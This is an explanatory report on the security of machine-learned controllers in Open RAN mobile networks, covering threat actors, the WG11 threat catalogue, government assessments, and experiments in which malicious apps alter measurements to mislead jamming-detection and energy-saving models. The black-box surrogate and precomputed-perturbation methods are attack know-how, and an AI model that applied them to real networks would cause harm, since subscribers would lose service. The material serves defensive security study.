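# Security of AI control in Open RAN: threats to the near-real-time and non-real-time controllers

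## What is Open RAN, and where does learned control sit in it?

Open RAN is an approach to building the radio side of a mobile network with parts from different suppliers that work together over published interfaces. The radio side, or radio access network (RAN), is everything between a phone and the operator's core network, which identifies subscribers and connects them to the internet. The main specifications come from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body that two operator-led groups formed in 2018, and the spelling "O-RAN" refers to those specifications. By October 2026 they included 162 titles, according to the alliance's *Statements and Announcements*. Among other things, they define two controllers that can run outside companies' software, much of it machine-learned, to adjust the network while it operates.

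### From one base station to three units

A phone joins a mobile network by sending a short radio signal to a nearby base station. The base station replies with permission to transmit, the phone asks for a connection, and the base station sends back the settings for it. The phone's closing message can also start its registration with the core network. In a traditional network, one supplier's equipment handles the base station's whole part in this exchange. O-RAN splits the work among three units. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a survey of the data that O-RAN networks produce, trace the exchange through them:

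- The radio unit sits at the antenna. It turns radio waves into digital samples and back, and does only the lowest layer of signal processing.
- The distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing and schedules transmissions, which means deciding, within milliseconds, which phone gets which part of the spectrum. It answers the phone's first signal.
- The central unit manages each connection from start to finish, including handovers, in which a phone moves from one cell to another. It also encrypts the traffic. It draws up the connection settings, and the distributed unit passes them to the phone.

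Dividing duties between the radio unit and the distributed unit involves a compromise. Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding O-RAN*, a tutorial on the architecture, that a radio unit with few duties is cheap and easy to install, but every duty moved out of it affects how fast its link to the distributed unit must be. The distributed and central units can run as software on ordinary servers, while the radio unit remains hardware.

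Polese and colleagues describe the traditional base station as a black box. Operators cannot fine-tune it, cannot easily coordinate it with its neighbours, and have few ways to combine it with another supplier's equipment. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) note in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* that a traditional RAN also keeps its measurements inside proprietary equipment, while O-RAN opens them to third-party apps. This matters for security as much as for competition. In a traditional network, one company writes the control logic, produces the data that feed it, and is responsible for both. In a disaggregated network, three or four companies can divide these roles, though an operator may still choose to buy everything from one.

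### Two controllers and their apps

The operator uses the Service Management and Orchestration system (SMO), which sits above the base stations, to configure the network, collect its alarms and keep its performance records. The SMO contains the slower of the two controllers, the non-real-time RAN Intelligent Controller (non-RT RIC). Its applications, called rApps, are used to improve the whole network, for example by saving energy or predicting which equipment needs maintenance. The faster controller, the near-real-time RIC (near-RT RIC), runs closer to the base stations. Its applications, called xApps, handle tasks such as balancing load between cells, steering traffic and recognising interference.

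The near-RT RIC also contains a shared data layer, a database that holds, for example, the list of connected base-station units and users. Because xApps both read from and write to this database, one xApp can act on a value that another company's xApp wrote.

Four interfaces carry most of the traffic relevant to control. The distributed and central units are called "E2 nodes" because they connect to the near-RT RIC over the E2 interface.

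| Interface | What it joins | What travels up | What travels down |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | E2 nodes and the near-RT RIC | Key performance measurements (KPMs), notices of events | Requests for reports, control commands, standing rules |
| A1 | Near-RT RIC and non-RT RIC | Messages about model training | Policies, supporting information, messages about model training |
| O1 | E2 nodes and near-RT RIC on one side, SMO on the other | Performance counters, fault alarms, configuration records | Configuration, software management |
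| R1 | The non-RT RIC and SMO on one side, rApps on the other | Network data and model services for the rApps | The rApps' own policies, requests and results |

KPMs are reported figures such as throughput, load or signal quality. An xApp subscribes to the ones it needs, and the E2 node sends them at set intervals or when a condition is met. *xDevSM* (Feraudo, Maxenti and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for writing xApps, describes the commands that xApps send back. An xApp can change the share of radio resources that a group of users receives, or order the handover of a single phone. In another mode, the E2 node pauses partway through a procedure until the controller answers or a timer runs out, so a slow controller delays the network's work.

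A1 controls the radio less directly. An A1 policy sets a goal or a limit, and the xApps find the commands that meet it. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the European standards body's edition of the basic O-RAN specification, makes these policies temporary. They expire, are lost when the near-RT RIC restarts, and must not be critical to traffic. While a policy is in force, however, it takes precedence over the standing configuration.

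The slow controller can also reach the base stations without going through the fast one. In one use case from ETSI's *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025), the non-RT RIC monitors how much capacity each "slice" uses, where a slice is a portion of the network that the operator sets aside for one kind of service. When one slice runs short and another has capacity to spare, the non-RT RIC changes their shares directly over O1.

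Neither controller is necessary for a phone call. ETSI requires E2 nodes to keep serving phones if the near-RT RIC fails, although some optimisation is lost. This requirement does not protect against a controller that keeps running and sends bad commands.

### Why speed divides the control

The non-RT RIC runs control loops that take more than 1 second, and the near-RT RIC runs loops that take 10 milliseconds to 1 second. In each loop, software receives measurements, makes a decision, and changes the network. The base station itself makes decisions needed in under 10 milliseconds, such as scheduling.

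The main reason for the division is that controlling more of the network takes longer. Polese and colleagues pair each time range with a typical number of devices. Network-wide policies concern more than a thousand devices, handover and load balancing more than a hundred, beam control about ten, and the choice of modulation for a signal just one. Managing a whole region requires data from many sources and a record of the past, neither of which is available in a few milliseconds. A controller that has to move a phone before its signal fades must therefore sit near the radio and use more limited data.

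Mayhoub and colleagues note that raw radio samples could saturate the links to the controllers and that they contain user information, so base stations often process them locally. Some xApps receive an image of the signal's energy across time and frequency instead of the raw samples. Researchers have also proposed dApps, another class of apps that would run in or beside the distributed and central units and react in under 10 milliseconds.

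Separating the loops also helps keep the network stable. ETSI states that, for any one use case, the slower loop must take significantly longer than the faster one for the solution to be stable. If an rApp revised its energy target before the xApps had finished moving users to meet the old one, each loop would be correcting for the other's incomplete changes.

### Where models learn and where they run

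O-RAN lets the training and inference of a machine-learning model happen in different places. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit recorded examples. During inference, the trained model takes in new data and returns a prediction or a decision.

Training usually takes place in the SMO, according to Mayhoub and colleagues, because the SMO has a view of the whole network and keeps its history. For a fast-loop model, the SMO usually gathers past measurements over O1 and trains the model on them. The operator then moves the model to the near-RT RIC, where an xApp uses it on live measurements from E2. The model therefore learns from historical O1 records that cover long intervals but makes decisions from recent, frequent E2 reports, and checking one stream reveals little about the other. A slow-loop model can be trained and run within the non-RT RIC,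 so it doesn't have to be moved.

The specifications for this traffic are still new. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) announced a definition of the A1 service for managing models, AI functions in the programming interfaces of the near-RT RIC, and tests for training, deploying and finding models over R1. The two controllers can use the A1 service to exchange queries about what training is possible and requests to start or cancel a training job. The announcement also introduced a specification for packaging a supplier's application so that an operator can load it into the SMO. O-RAN SC, the community that writes reference software for O-RAN, has an open-source version of the model's path. Its *AI/ML Framework* has components for extracting data, managing training and storing models, and an adapter for running them in the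 near-RT RIC.

Other layouts are possible. 3GPP, the body that writes the underlying 5G standards, allows training in the management system and inference in the base station in its specification *38.300v19.3.0*. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Evolution of O-RAN Near-RT RIC toward 6G* (2025) describes a future near-RT RIC that serves as a local hub for federated learning, in which many devices train a model on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model.

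Many xApps and rApps follow fixed rules and contain no learned model. Mayhoub and colleagues place "agentic" apps at the other end of the range. In these apps, large language models translate an operator's written goal, such as reducing the energy use of one slice, into policies or commands, so text becomes an input to network control alongside the measurements.

### One energy-saving decision, step by step

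At night many cells are nearly idle, and an operator can save power by putting some of them to sleep. The following illustrative example combines functions that O-RAN provides and assumes four suppliers: one for the base stations, one for the platforms of both controllers, and a separate developer for each of the two apps.

1. **The network reports its load.** Distributed and central units send counters of users and traffic to the SMO over O1. The base-station supplier wrote the software that counts. The data come from the operator's network and, for figures such as signal strength, ultimately from subscribers' phones.
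2. **The rApp predicts a quiet period.** It obtains the counters over R1, and its model forecasts that one cell will have almost no users between 1 and 5 a.m., while a neighbouring cell has room for those who remain. The rApp developer supplied this logic. The base stations supplied the counters, and past counters trained the model.
3. **The rApp sets a policy.** The non-RT RIC sends it over A1: save energy at this cell, provided that users keep a minimum speed. A1 has a policy type for the purpose, to which the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) reports an addition about external power. The platform supplier's software carries the message. Its content is the rApp's output, which the near-RT RIC receives as an instruction.
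4. **The xApp moves the users.** It reads recent KPMs for the few phones left in the cell, picks a new cell for each, and sends handover commands over E2. The xApp developer supplied the logic. The data now have three origins: measurements from the base stations and phones, the policy from the rApp, and whatever other xApps have written to the shared data layer.
5. **The base station obeys.** The central unit carries out the handovers, and the empty cell goes to sleep. All the software in this step belongs to the base-station supplier, but the decision came from outside.
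6. **Measurements return.** New KPMs reach the xApp over E2 within the fast loop, and if the neighbouring cell is filling up the xApp can spread the users differently. Slower counters reach the SMO over O1, where the rApp can keep the policy or withdraw it. These counters may later help to train the next version of the model.

By the fourth step, a single handover depends on software from all four suppliers. The xApp's developer controls none of the data that enter the app, and the base-station supplier did not write the logic that produces the command its equipment carries out. The operator can authenticate each connection, but that does not show whether the data sent over it are accurate. The last step adds a delayed effect, because a wrong figure can distort both a decision made tonight and a model deployed next month.

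Apps can also conflict with each other even when none is malicious. A load-balancing xApp might send users back to the cell that the energy-saving xApp is emptying. The near-RT RIC includes functions to resolve such conflicts between xApps. The O-RAN ALLIANCE did not publish its first technical report on conflicts among rApps' use of R1 services until 2026.

### Three ways to attack a learned model

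The controllers are exposed to conventional software attacks, like any other computer system. Using learned models exposes them to further attacks, which differ in when the attacker acts and what the attacker changes. The terms for these attacks come from general machine learning research, and ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) draws on the taxonomy of NIST, the US standards agency.

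In **evasion**, the attacker alters the data going into a trained model during inference so that it decides wrongly, without changing the model itself. The change can be small, because a model may react sharply to differences that a person would ignore. In the energy-saving example, altered load figures could make a busy cell look idle, and the rApp would then act on false data while working as designed. Gajjar and colleagues tested evasion on an energy-saving rApp, which they treated as representative of apps on the non-RT RIC, and on an xApp that classifies interference.

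In **poisoning**, an attacker corrupts the records a model learns from, before or during training. The resulting error affects every network where the operator installs the model. It remains even if later measurements are correct, until someone finds the bad records and retrains the model. In the example, false counters in the SMO's archive could teach the rApp that a certain cell is always quiet on Fridays.

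**A backdoor** is a fault that an attacker plants in a model during training and that shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model performs normally and passes ordinary accuracy tests. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a dishonest model supplier could plant one directly. Gajjar and colleagues also use the word for hidden code in an app, which needs no learned model and stays dormant while the operator checks the app, then becomes active later.

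Writing on O-RAN also uses "poisoning" loosely. Some authors call it "telemetry poisoning" when an attacker falsifies live measurements on their way to a trained model, which is evasion by the definitions above.

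## Who could attack the controllers, and what does splitting them in two change?

To use any of these methods, an attacker must first reach an app, its data, or the radio signals that the data describe. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes five threats to the non-RT RIC that come through software or management systems: a malicious app supplier, a compromised build process, a legitimate app with too many permissions, an intruder in the hosting platform, and a rogue administrator. The near-RT RIC faces the same five because it also runs third-party apps on shared computers. Two more threats come from the radio side: a false or compromised E2 node, and a hostile phone or jammer.

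### What access each attacker needs

| Attacker | Access needed | Loop reached |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious app supplier | An operator willing to install its app | Fast loop with an xApp, slow loop with an rApp |
| Compromised build process | A way into an honest supplier's development systems | The same, possibly at every operator that buys the app |
| Honest app with too many permissions | None beyond what the operator has already granted | Either, but rApps can obtain data from the whole network |
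| Intruder in the hosting platform | A foothold in the cloud software or in another app | Whichever controller runs there |
| Rogue administrator | Valid management credentials | Slow loop, and through the SMO the equipment below it |
| False or compromised E2 node | A node's credentials, or control of a genuine distributed or central unit | Fast loop over E2, slow loop over O1 |
| Hostile phone or jammer | A radio within range and, for most phone attacks, a subscription | Fast loop through measurements, slow loop through the counters they feed |

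The first two attackers don't have to break into the operator's network. A malicious supplier sells the operator a harmful app. In a build attack, someone tampers with an honest supplier's development systems, and the supplier unknowingly ships the harmful code. Riggio points out that the platform's access checks work correctly throughout such an attack, because the operator has authorised the app.

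Riggio writes that the specifications do not require O-RAN apps to carry a digital signature, but the O-RAN ALLIANCE, in an undated review of its 2025 security work, lists signing by the vendor and checking by the SMO as mandatory. Even a mandatory signature would not stop either attacker, because it proves only that nobody has changed the package since the vendor signed it.

Excess permissions do no harm by themselves, but an intruder who takes over an app inherits them. Riggio's example is an energy-saving rApp that can read handover records from every cell in the country, far more than it needs. Software that looks for unusual behaviour is unlikely to detect an intruder reading those records, because the app normally reads them. The operator has to narrow the permissions before the app starts running.

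The platform intruder bypasses app permissions. Several apps usually share one platform, and according to Riggio the specifications leave how well they are isolated from each other largely to the platform's vendor. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group's *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), a study for the governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, found more high-rated threats against this shared cloud platform (18% of the total) than against any other part of Open RAN.

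The O-RAN ALLIANCE's documents are inconsistent about rogue administrators. Its security working group, WG11, maintains a catalogue of threats. The version in *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025) assumes that "administrators, integrators, operators and orchestrators are trustworthy" and properly trained. Yet in a March 2025 security update, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reported a rise in successful attacks on telecom networks by insiders working for foreign states. The same update describes WG11's approach as "zero trust", meaning that its requirements should hold even when an attacker is already inside the network. An operator that relies on the catalogue's assumption cannot also claim protection against its own staff.

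E2 nodes are easier to reach physically than the controllers. The Quad working group assumed that distributed units stand in local facilities shared with other tenants, such as the basement of a building, while the SMO sits in a large, secured data centre. The O-RAN specifications protect E2 with IPsec, which encrypts the traffic and authenticates both ends. But an attacker who controls a genuine node can send false reports over its authenticated, encrypted connection. In 2024 WG11 also required the near-RT RIC to validate what it receives over E2. These checks can reject malformed or impossible values, but plausible false values are much harder to catch.

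An attacker using a phone or jammer needs the least access but also has the least control. They can change what the network measures, but cannot choose which app receives the measurements or what the app does with them. The 2025 catalogue covers radio jamming and spoofing, but it excludes phones as components and assumes that the network meets 3GPP's own security requirements. A subscriber's phone that deliberately reports false signal strength is therefore not clearly covered by either set of standards, because 3GPP specifies the phone while an O-RAN app acts on its report.

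### Speed against reach

A compromised near-RT RIC can start doing harm in well under a second, before any person could intervene, because its xApps command base stations directly. The 2022 edition of the WG11 catalogue describes a malicious xApp that identifies phones, tracks where they are and changes their priority. But the damage is confined to the cells connected to that controller, and the operator can disconnect the controller while the base stations keep serving phones.

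The non-RT RIC works more slowly but has wider influence, through its network-wide data, its policies and its role in training models. An attacker who controls it might never need to send an obviously harmful command. The effects of a small bias in a policy, applied across a region for weeks, could be mistaken for growing demand. The slower pace gives staff time to check a decision, but this helps only if something prompts them to look.

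An attacker who wants to disrupt one stadium during one match would do better with an xApp or a nearby radio. An rApp would be more useful for tracking subscribers around a country, or for degrading one company's service without being noticed.

Splitting control between two controllers limits some attacks. A compromised xApp does not automatically gain access to the SMO's archive of network data. A compromised rApp cannot normally order the handover of a particular phone, because it has to act through a policy or a configuration change. But these limits depend on what each controller accepts from the other.

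### How trust passes down A1

The specifications require both ends of the A1 link to prove their identity with certificates, and they protect messages from being read or altered in transit. They also call for limiting the service to authorised parties. These measures stop an outsider from posing as the non-RT RIC, but they do not prevent the real non-RT RIC from sending a harmful policy.

Riggio found that the open-source reference version of the non-RT RIC checks whether a policy has the required fields and whether its values lie within the declared limits. It does not compare the policy with earlier ones from the same rApp or with network conditions. The near-RT RIC and its xApps then carry out the policy without independently checking where its content came from.

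The consequences are easiest to see in order:

1. A compromised rApp writes a policy that lowers the priority of one slice.
2. The non-RT RIC accepts it, because the rApp has permission and the values are within range.
3. The near-RT RIC accepts it, because it comes from an authenticated non-RT RIC.
4. A sound xApp works out the commands that best meet the policy.
5. The base stations carry out those commands.

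Only the rApp has been compromised. Every later component works as designed, so testing the near-RT RIC would find no faults. Riggio argues that if the attacker takes over the non-RT RIC itself, the two controllers are effectively no longer separate, because the attacker can then write policies with the platform's full authority.

A1 policies give an attacker only limited control over the near-RT RIC. They are temporary, and they can request only what some policy type can express and some xApp can carry out. A fault that the attacker plants in a model during training lasts longer, because it enters the near-RT RIC with the model and does not expire as a policy does.

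The non-RT RIC also depends on the results that come back from the network. False figures from an E2 node or a malicious app can lead it to issue a bad policy, which the near-RT RIC then applies, even though neither controller has been compromised.

### The WG11 threat catalogue

WG11's catalogue is the main official list of threats. It is a technical report that imposes no requirements, but WG11 uses it to decide what to put in its binding specifications. Its three-stage method comes from ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information-security risk.

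In the first stage, WG11 identifies who runs the system, what needs protecting, where the weaknesses are and which threats could exploit them. Each entry in the 2025 version gives the type of threat, the weakness behind it, the affected assets and the property at stake, such as confidentiality or availability. The second stage rates the risk, which the catalogue defines as:

Risk = (probability that a threat exploits a vulnerability) × (total impact if it does)

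WG11 assigns levels of likelihood and severity and combines them in a matrix. In the last stage, the organisation responsible decides whether to reduce the risk with a control, stop the activity that causes it, share it with an insurer or contractor, or accept it.

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), an edition of the catalogue's older version 3, has separate groups of threats for the near-RT RIC, the non-RT RIC, xApps, rApps, and the A1, E2 and R1 interfaces. The entries cover attacks and accidents, such as unintended conflicts between xApps.

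AI now makes up much more of the list. The 2022 edition contained 122 threats, and the Quad working group took only three on machine learning from it: poisoning training data, altering a model, and "transfer learning" attacks, in which a fault in a ready-made model carries over to a new model built from it. In 2024 WG11 added 39 AI threats, drawing on lists from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The new threats included stealing a model, tampering with its output, and trying to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. By March 2025 the catalogue had over 160 threats, so roughly a quarter concerned AI.

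In February 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE released version 8.0, which added AI threats focused on evasion and rated their risks. It also named the vulnerabilities behind the AI threats already in the catalogue. Version 9.00 followed in July. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, it corrected the affected assets listed for some AI threats and changed the method to record residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for the security requirements.

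The change in method addresses a weakness that the Quad working group identified in 2023. The catalogue let existing controls lower its ratings for both severity and likelihood, but the group argued that a control can make an attack less likely without reducing the damage if it succeeds. Recording residual risk separately should show more clearly how much a rating depends on controls that an operator may not have switched on.

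The number of entries in a threat list is a poor measure of the size of the danger. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, an experimental study of an open-source O-RAN network, cites a 2024 figure that 60% of identified risks concern denial of service or degraded performance. The Quad working group put denial of service at 27%, after splitting each threat by component and type of harm, which turned 82 distinct threats into 1,338 entries. Dividing the same list differently would give a different percentage.

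### What governments concluded

Four official assessments appeared between February 2022 and May 2023. They covered different questions, so their findings cannot be compared on a single scale. The Quad report, the last of the four, also summarises the other three.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published its analysis of Open RAN security in February 2022. BSI rated how likely harm was from the viewpoints of users, operators and the state, but not how severe it would be. Because many security measures in the specifications were optional, it considered a best case with all of them in place and a worst case with none. It concluded that the specifications did not follow security by design and left too much undefined, including the security of apps.

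In May 2022, the EU's NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together national cybersecurity authorities, assessed whether Open RAN raised or lowered each known risk relative to traditional networks. It found a larger attack surface and immature specifications, and advised a cautious transition. It also saw possible benefits, such as interfaces that operators can inspect.

In September 2022 the US agencies CISA and NSA listed apps, AI, the management of many vendors and the link to the radio unit as four areas that needed attention. They warned that models could behave unpredictably after data poisoning. They were the most optimistic of the three, concluding that continued industry work could overcome the problems.

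The Quad working group was the only one of the four to rate individual threats by both likelihood and impact. It rated 46% of its 1,338 threats high. Only 55, or 4%, were unique to Open RAN, and the group concluded that Open RAN enlarges the attack surface only marginally. That conclusion depends heavily on the number of threats, but the 55 include all the threats it tied specifically to the two controllers and their apps, and it rated two thirds of them high. Sixteen of the 55 concerned machine learning.

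The group acknowledged that its ratings were partly subjective because it had too little data for a quantitative assessment. It tested the link between the radio unit and the distributed unit in the laboratory and left the controllers' intelligence for future study. All four assessments also predate WG11's 2024 update, which greatly expanded its list of AI threats. The O-RAN ALLIANCE planned to update its own initial risk analysis during 2026 to reflect the protections it has since specified.

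### How severe is a malicious rApp?

The Quad report's appendix lists "Malicious rApp" eight times, once for each combination of component and type of harm, and rates it high every time. It rates a malicious xApp medium. The report therefore does not support Riggio's claim that it gives threats from rApps and the non-RT RIC only a medium severity rating, which he argues should be higher.

The confusion comes from one of the four scores behind each rating. "Service impact" measures the effect on a single subscriber's connection, and "scale of impact" measures how much of the network is affected. These two scores combine to give the impact, and "exposure" and "attacker value" combine in the same way to give the likelihood.

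| Target | Service impact | Scale of impact | Exposure | Attacker value | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-RT RIC and xApps | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-RT RIC, rApps, A1 and R1 | Medium | High | Low | High | High |
| E2 | Medium | High | High | High | High |

The group gave rApps a medium score for service impact because they mainly optimise the network. It reasoned that a compromise might degrade service but would not cause anything as serious as a dropped session. The high score for scale raised the overall impact to high. Likelihood was medium because rApps have low exposure but high value to attackers. In the group's matrix, high impact and medium likelihood count as high risk.

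Riggio is in effect objecting to the score for service impact, and his objections have some force. He argues that a malicious rApp can teach the controller's own model to settle on poor settings, so the harm continues after the bad policy ends. He also reports an experiment in which data available to an rApp with excessive permissions revealed how phones moved. Neither harm fits the group's premise of a temporary drop in quality. That premise is also doubtful because an energy-saving rApp that puts a busy cell to sleep could plausibly end calls. But a high score for service impact would not change the overall rating, and the group had already rated the tracking of phones in the non-RT RIC as a high risk.

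His criticism of the method is stronger. The Quad working group sorted threats with STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for classifying them as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service or elevation of privilege. Riggio argues that STRIDE has no category for an authorised rApp that sends valid but biased policies. This is overstated, since the group listed malicious rApps under tampering, but its treatment of A1 shows the problem he describes. The 2022 catalogue had an entry for false or malicious policies from the non-RT RIC, which the group removed as a duplicate of a general entry on misconfigured components. The A1 threats it kept concern untrusted connections and the reading or alteration of messages, so its list no longer had a separate entry for harmful policies from a properly connected controller.

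The medium rating for xApps deserves more scrutiny than the high rating for rApps. Under the group's matrices, raising either the exposure or the attacker value of xApps by one level would make their overall risk high. An operator whose xApps can steer individual phones, or whose near-RT RICs run at many lightly guarded sites, has good reason to raise one of those levels.

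## Can false measurements mislead a model while it runs?

False measurements can mislead a running model, at least in test networks and simulators. By changing the measurements that a trained model reads, researchers have made an xApp miss a jammer, made an rApp switch off cells at peak hours, and drawn phones to the wrong cell.

The attacks differ mainly in where the false measurements enter. Another app can change data that have already reached the controller, or a cell, a phone or an intruder on the link can falsify them before they arrive. Good access controls would stop most tampering by other apps, but they do little about a genuine cell or phone that supplies false data.

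### How one false figure reaches a command

Most xApps use measurements taken elsewhere. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) traces the data through traffic steering, the task of choosing which cell serves each phone. One xApp collects measurements from the E2 nodes and writes them to the shared data layer. A second reads a phone's measurements and predicts its throughput in its current cell and each neighbouring cell. A third looks for phones with unusual readings. A fourth combines this information with an A1 policy and picks a cell, and a fifth sends the command. If the original measurement is false, the phone can be assigned to the wrong cell even though every xApp has worked correctly.

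Dayaratne and colleagues assumed that a malicious xApp could read and write the shared data layer, and cited a WG11 study that found no authentication or authorisation on the databases. The rules have since become stricter. A 2025 edition of WG11's requirements, cited by Gajjar and colleagues, requires the near-RT RIC to authenticate an xApp before letting it use the shared data layer. An authenticated xApp can still have more rights than it needs.

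A small change can be enough because a classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and an input near a border can easily cross it. If *f* is the model, *x* the true input and *δ* the attacker's change, evasion succeeds when

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest change the attacker allows, usually to avoid notice. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker has to make the model give one particular wrong answer, such as "switch off both cells".

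The attacker must know which change to the measurements will mislead the model. In a "white-box" attack they have the model, in a "black-box" attack they see only its inputs and outputs, and in a "grey-box" attack they have partial knowledge. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) points out that a black-box attacker can build an approximation of the model, design an attack on the approximation, and then transfer it to the original. Keeping a model's internals secret is therefore weak protection on a platform where apps can observe each other's inputs and decisions.

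### The 2024 experiment

The two fullest tests of an attack from inside the near-RT RIC both targeted an xApp that detects jamming. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built one version of the detector that reads spectrograms (images of the radio signal) and another that reads four KPMs. They added a malicious xApp with access to the same database and complete knowledge of the detector's model. It altered the stored data so that the detector would report no jamming while a jammer was transmitting.

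At the largest change tested, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the image version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the KPM version. Throughput on the radio testbed also fell. This was close to a worst case, since the attacker had the model and the jammer was deliberately strong. The tests did not show whether an attacker without the model could do as much.

### An attacker who sees only inputs and answers

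Gajjar and colleagues answered this question in December 2025. In their attack, an installed app reads the measurements, observes the victim model's decisions, and writes altered measurements back. The attack assumes no knowledge of the victim's model. The app needs write access, which an operator might grant by mistake when read access would be enough. They add that most controllers do not monitor an app's behaviour after installation.

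The malicious app first monitors the victim and trains its own model to produce the same outputs. It then finds changes that mislead this copy and applies them to the victim's data.

The xApp test used a testbed much like the one from 2024. A base station and a phone exchanged real radio signals while a jammer interfered with the phone's transmissions. The near-RT RIC ran O-RAN SC's software, with a simplified version of the E2 link. The attacker saw the detector's answers to 3,000 images, half of them with interference, and used them to train copies of the detector with five different designs. The copies gave the same answer as the detector on 62% to 99.6% of images.

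At the largest change, a single alteration applied to every image, made using the best copy whose design differed from the victim's, cut the victim detector's accuracy to 37%. Guessing would score 50%, since the detector chooses between two answers. Using a copy with the victim's own design lowered accuracy to 36%, so the attacker gained very little from knowing the design.

The size of the change mattered much more. At the smallest size Gajjar and colleagues tested, the same kind of alteration left accuracy at about 95% or higher for every copy. These results don't fit well with the common description of evasion as an imperceptible change, and the researchers leave to future work how noticeable the larger changes would be. The images also came from one laboratory set-up with one kind of interference, which probably made the victim app easier to copy than one trained on a varied network.

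A version of the detector that reads KPMs was also vulnerable. Its accuracy was 97.9% before the attack, and the attacker's copy matched its answers 97.7% of the time.

The xApp's wrong answers affected the network because the base station acts on them. When the xApp reports interference, the base station adapts its modulation and coding, the settings that trade speed for resistance to errors. Gajjar and colleagues said in a July 2026 presentation that the misled xApp left the base station on fixed settings, so more blocks of data arrived with errors and throughput fell. They show the loss only in charts and give no overall percentage.

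### How long an alteration takes to compute

An attacker can compute a fresh alteration for each new input, but this often takes too long in the near-RT RIC, where the fast loop has to finish within 1 second. The fastest method that Gajjar and colleagues tried took about 1.4 seconds per alteration on a lightweight copy and 4 seconds on a deeper one. The detector had usually read the true data before the false data were ready, so 64.5% of the images escaped alteration with the lightweight copy and 87.5% with the deeper one.

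Those two percentages correspond to a new image about every half second. That fits the 2024 testbed, where Chiejina and colleagues measured 546 milliseconds for the whole loop, from receiving radio samples to sending a command. Their KPM loop took 56 milliseconds, because a few numbers can be sent much faster than an image. Gajjar and colleagues did not report how long altering KPMs takes, so it is unclear whether an attacker would find the KPM loop harder or easier to keep up with.

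An attacker can avoid the delay of computing a new alteration for each input by calculating in advance one change that misleads the model on most inputs, then adding it to each input as it arrives. In the live test, this lowered throughput more consistently than fresh alterations did, because with the slower method the detector's output was still correct some of the time.

Precomputing the alterations weakens the attack less than one might expect. For the same maximum change, fresh alterations did more damage, but they also changed the data more on average. It is fairer to compare alterations of similar average size. Across the four copies that did not share the victim's design, precomputed alterations cut accuracy to an average of 61%, against 65% for fresh ones, with changes about a fifth smaller. Gajjar and colleagues say that precomputed alterations worked better for every copy, but in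 their own figures for one copy, fresh alterations cut accuracy to 50% and the precomputed one only to 76%.

The speed of the fast loop therefore hinders one class of evasion but does not rule out evasion altogether. How much it hinders that class depends on the size of the copy and on the computer, since both affect how long the attack takes. In 2024, the malicious xApp worked from the victim's own small model and computed new alterations quickly enough to reduce throughput. A version of that attack with more steps did slightly less harm, which Chiejina and colleagues attributed to the extra time it needed.

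### The slower loop removes the time limit

Gajjar and colleagues ran their second test on an rApp that saves power by switching cells off. Each site has a coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and two capacity cells, which add speed nearby. The rApp reads how much of their spectrum these cells and neighbouring cells are using, then switches one or both capacity cells on or off, which gives it six possible outputs.

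The study used 40 days of records from a real city network, taken every 15 minutes, to train and attack the model. It then tested the effects of a wrong decision on a commercial emulator, which imitates base stations and phones. The emulated network had three coverage cells and six capacity cells, with up to 55 phones on the capacity cells at busy times.

A single precomputed change, at the largest size tested and based on the most successful copy, made the rApp give a wrong answer 90% of the time and the attacker's chosen answer 69% of the time. At the smallest size, changes based on copies whose design differed from the victim's caused wrong answers only 6% to 12% of the time. With one copy, a larger change sometimes made the attacker's chosen answer less likely, and at one size that answer never appeared.

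In the emulator, the attack switched off two of the six capacity cells during peak use. The phones on those cells moved to the coverage cell, which could not carry the extra traffic, and download throughput dropped suddenly. Gajjar and colleagues again show the drop only in a chart.

Computing 500 fresh alterations took 29.75 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. That would be too slow for most fast-loop decisions, but an rApp that works from 15-minute records leaves enough time to compute about 250 alterations between records. An attack on thousands of cells would still run short of time, as Gajjar and colleagues note, unless the attacker used a precomputed alteration. False decisions also last longer in the slow loop. A misled xApp may correct itself at the next reading, so the attacker has to keep interfering, whereas an rApp's decision can stand for minutes or hours.

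### Training a model to resist

Researchers have tested two ways of hardening a model against these attacks. Neither slows the model while it runs, which makes both attractive for the fast loop.

In **adversarial training**, the developer adds altered examples to the training data, each labeled with the correct answer, so the model learns to ignore the alterations.

In **distillation**, the developer trains one model and then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The first model's probabilities are softened by a "temperature" *T*:

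*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for answer *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the resulting probability. Suppose that "interference" scores 4 and "no interference" scores 0. The model assigns interference a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1, but only 60% at a temperature of 10. A second model trained on these less extreme probabilities tends to change its answers less abruptly, so an attacker learns less from it about which direction to change an input.

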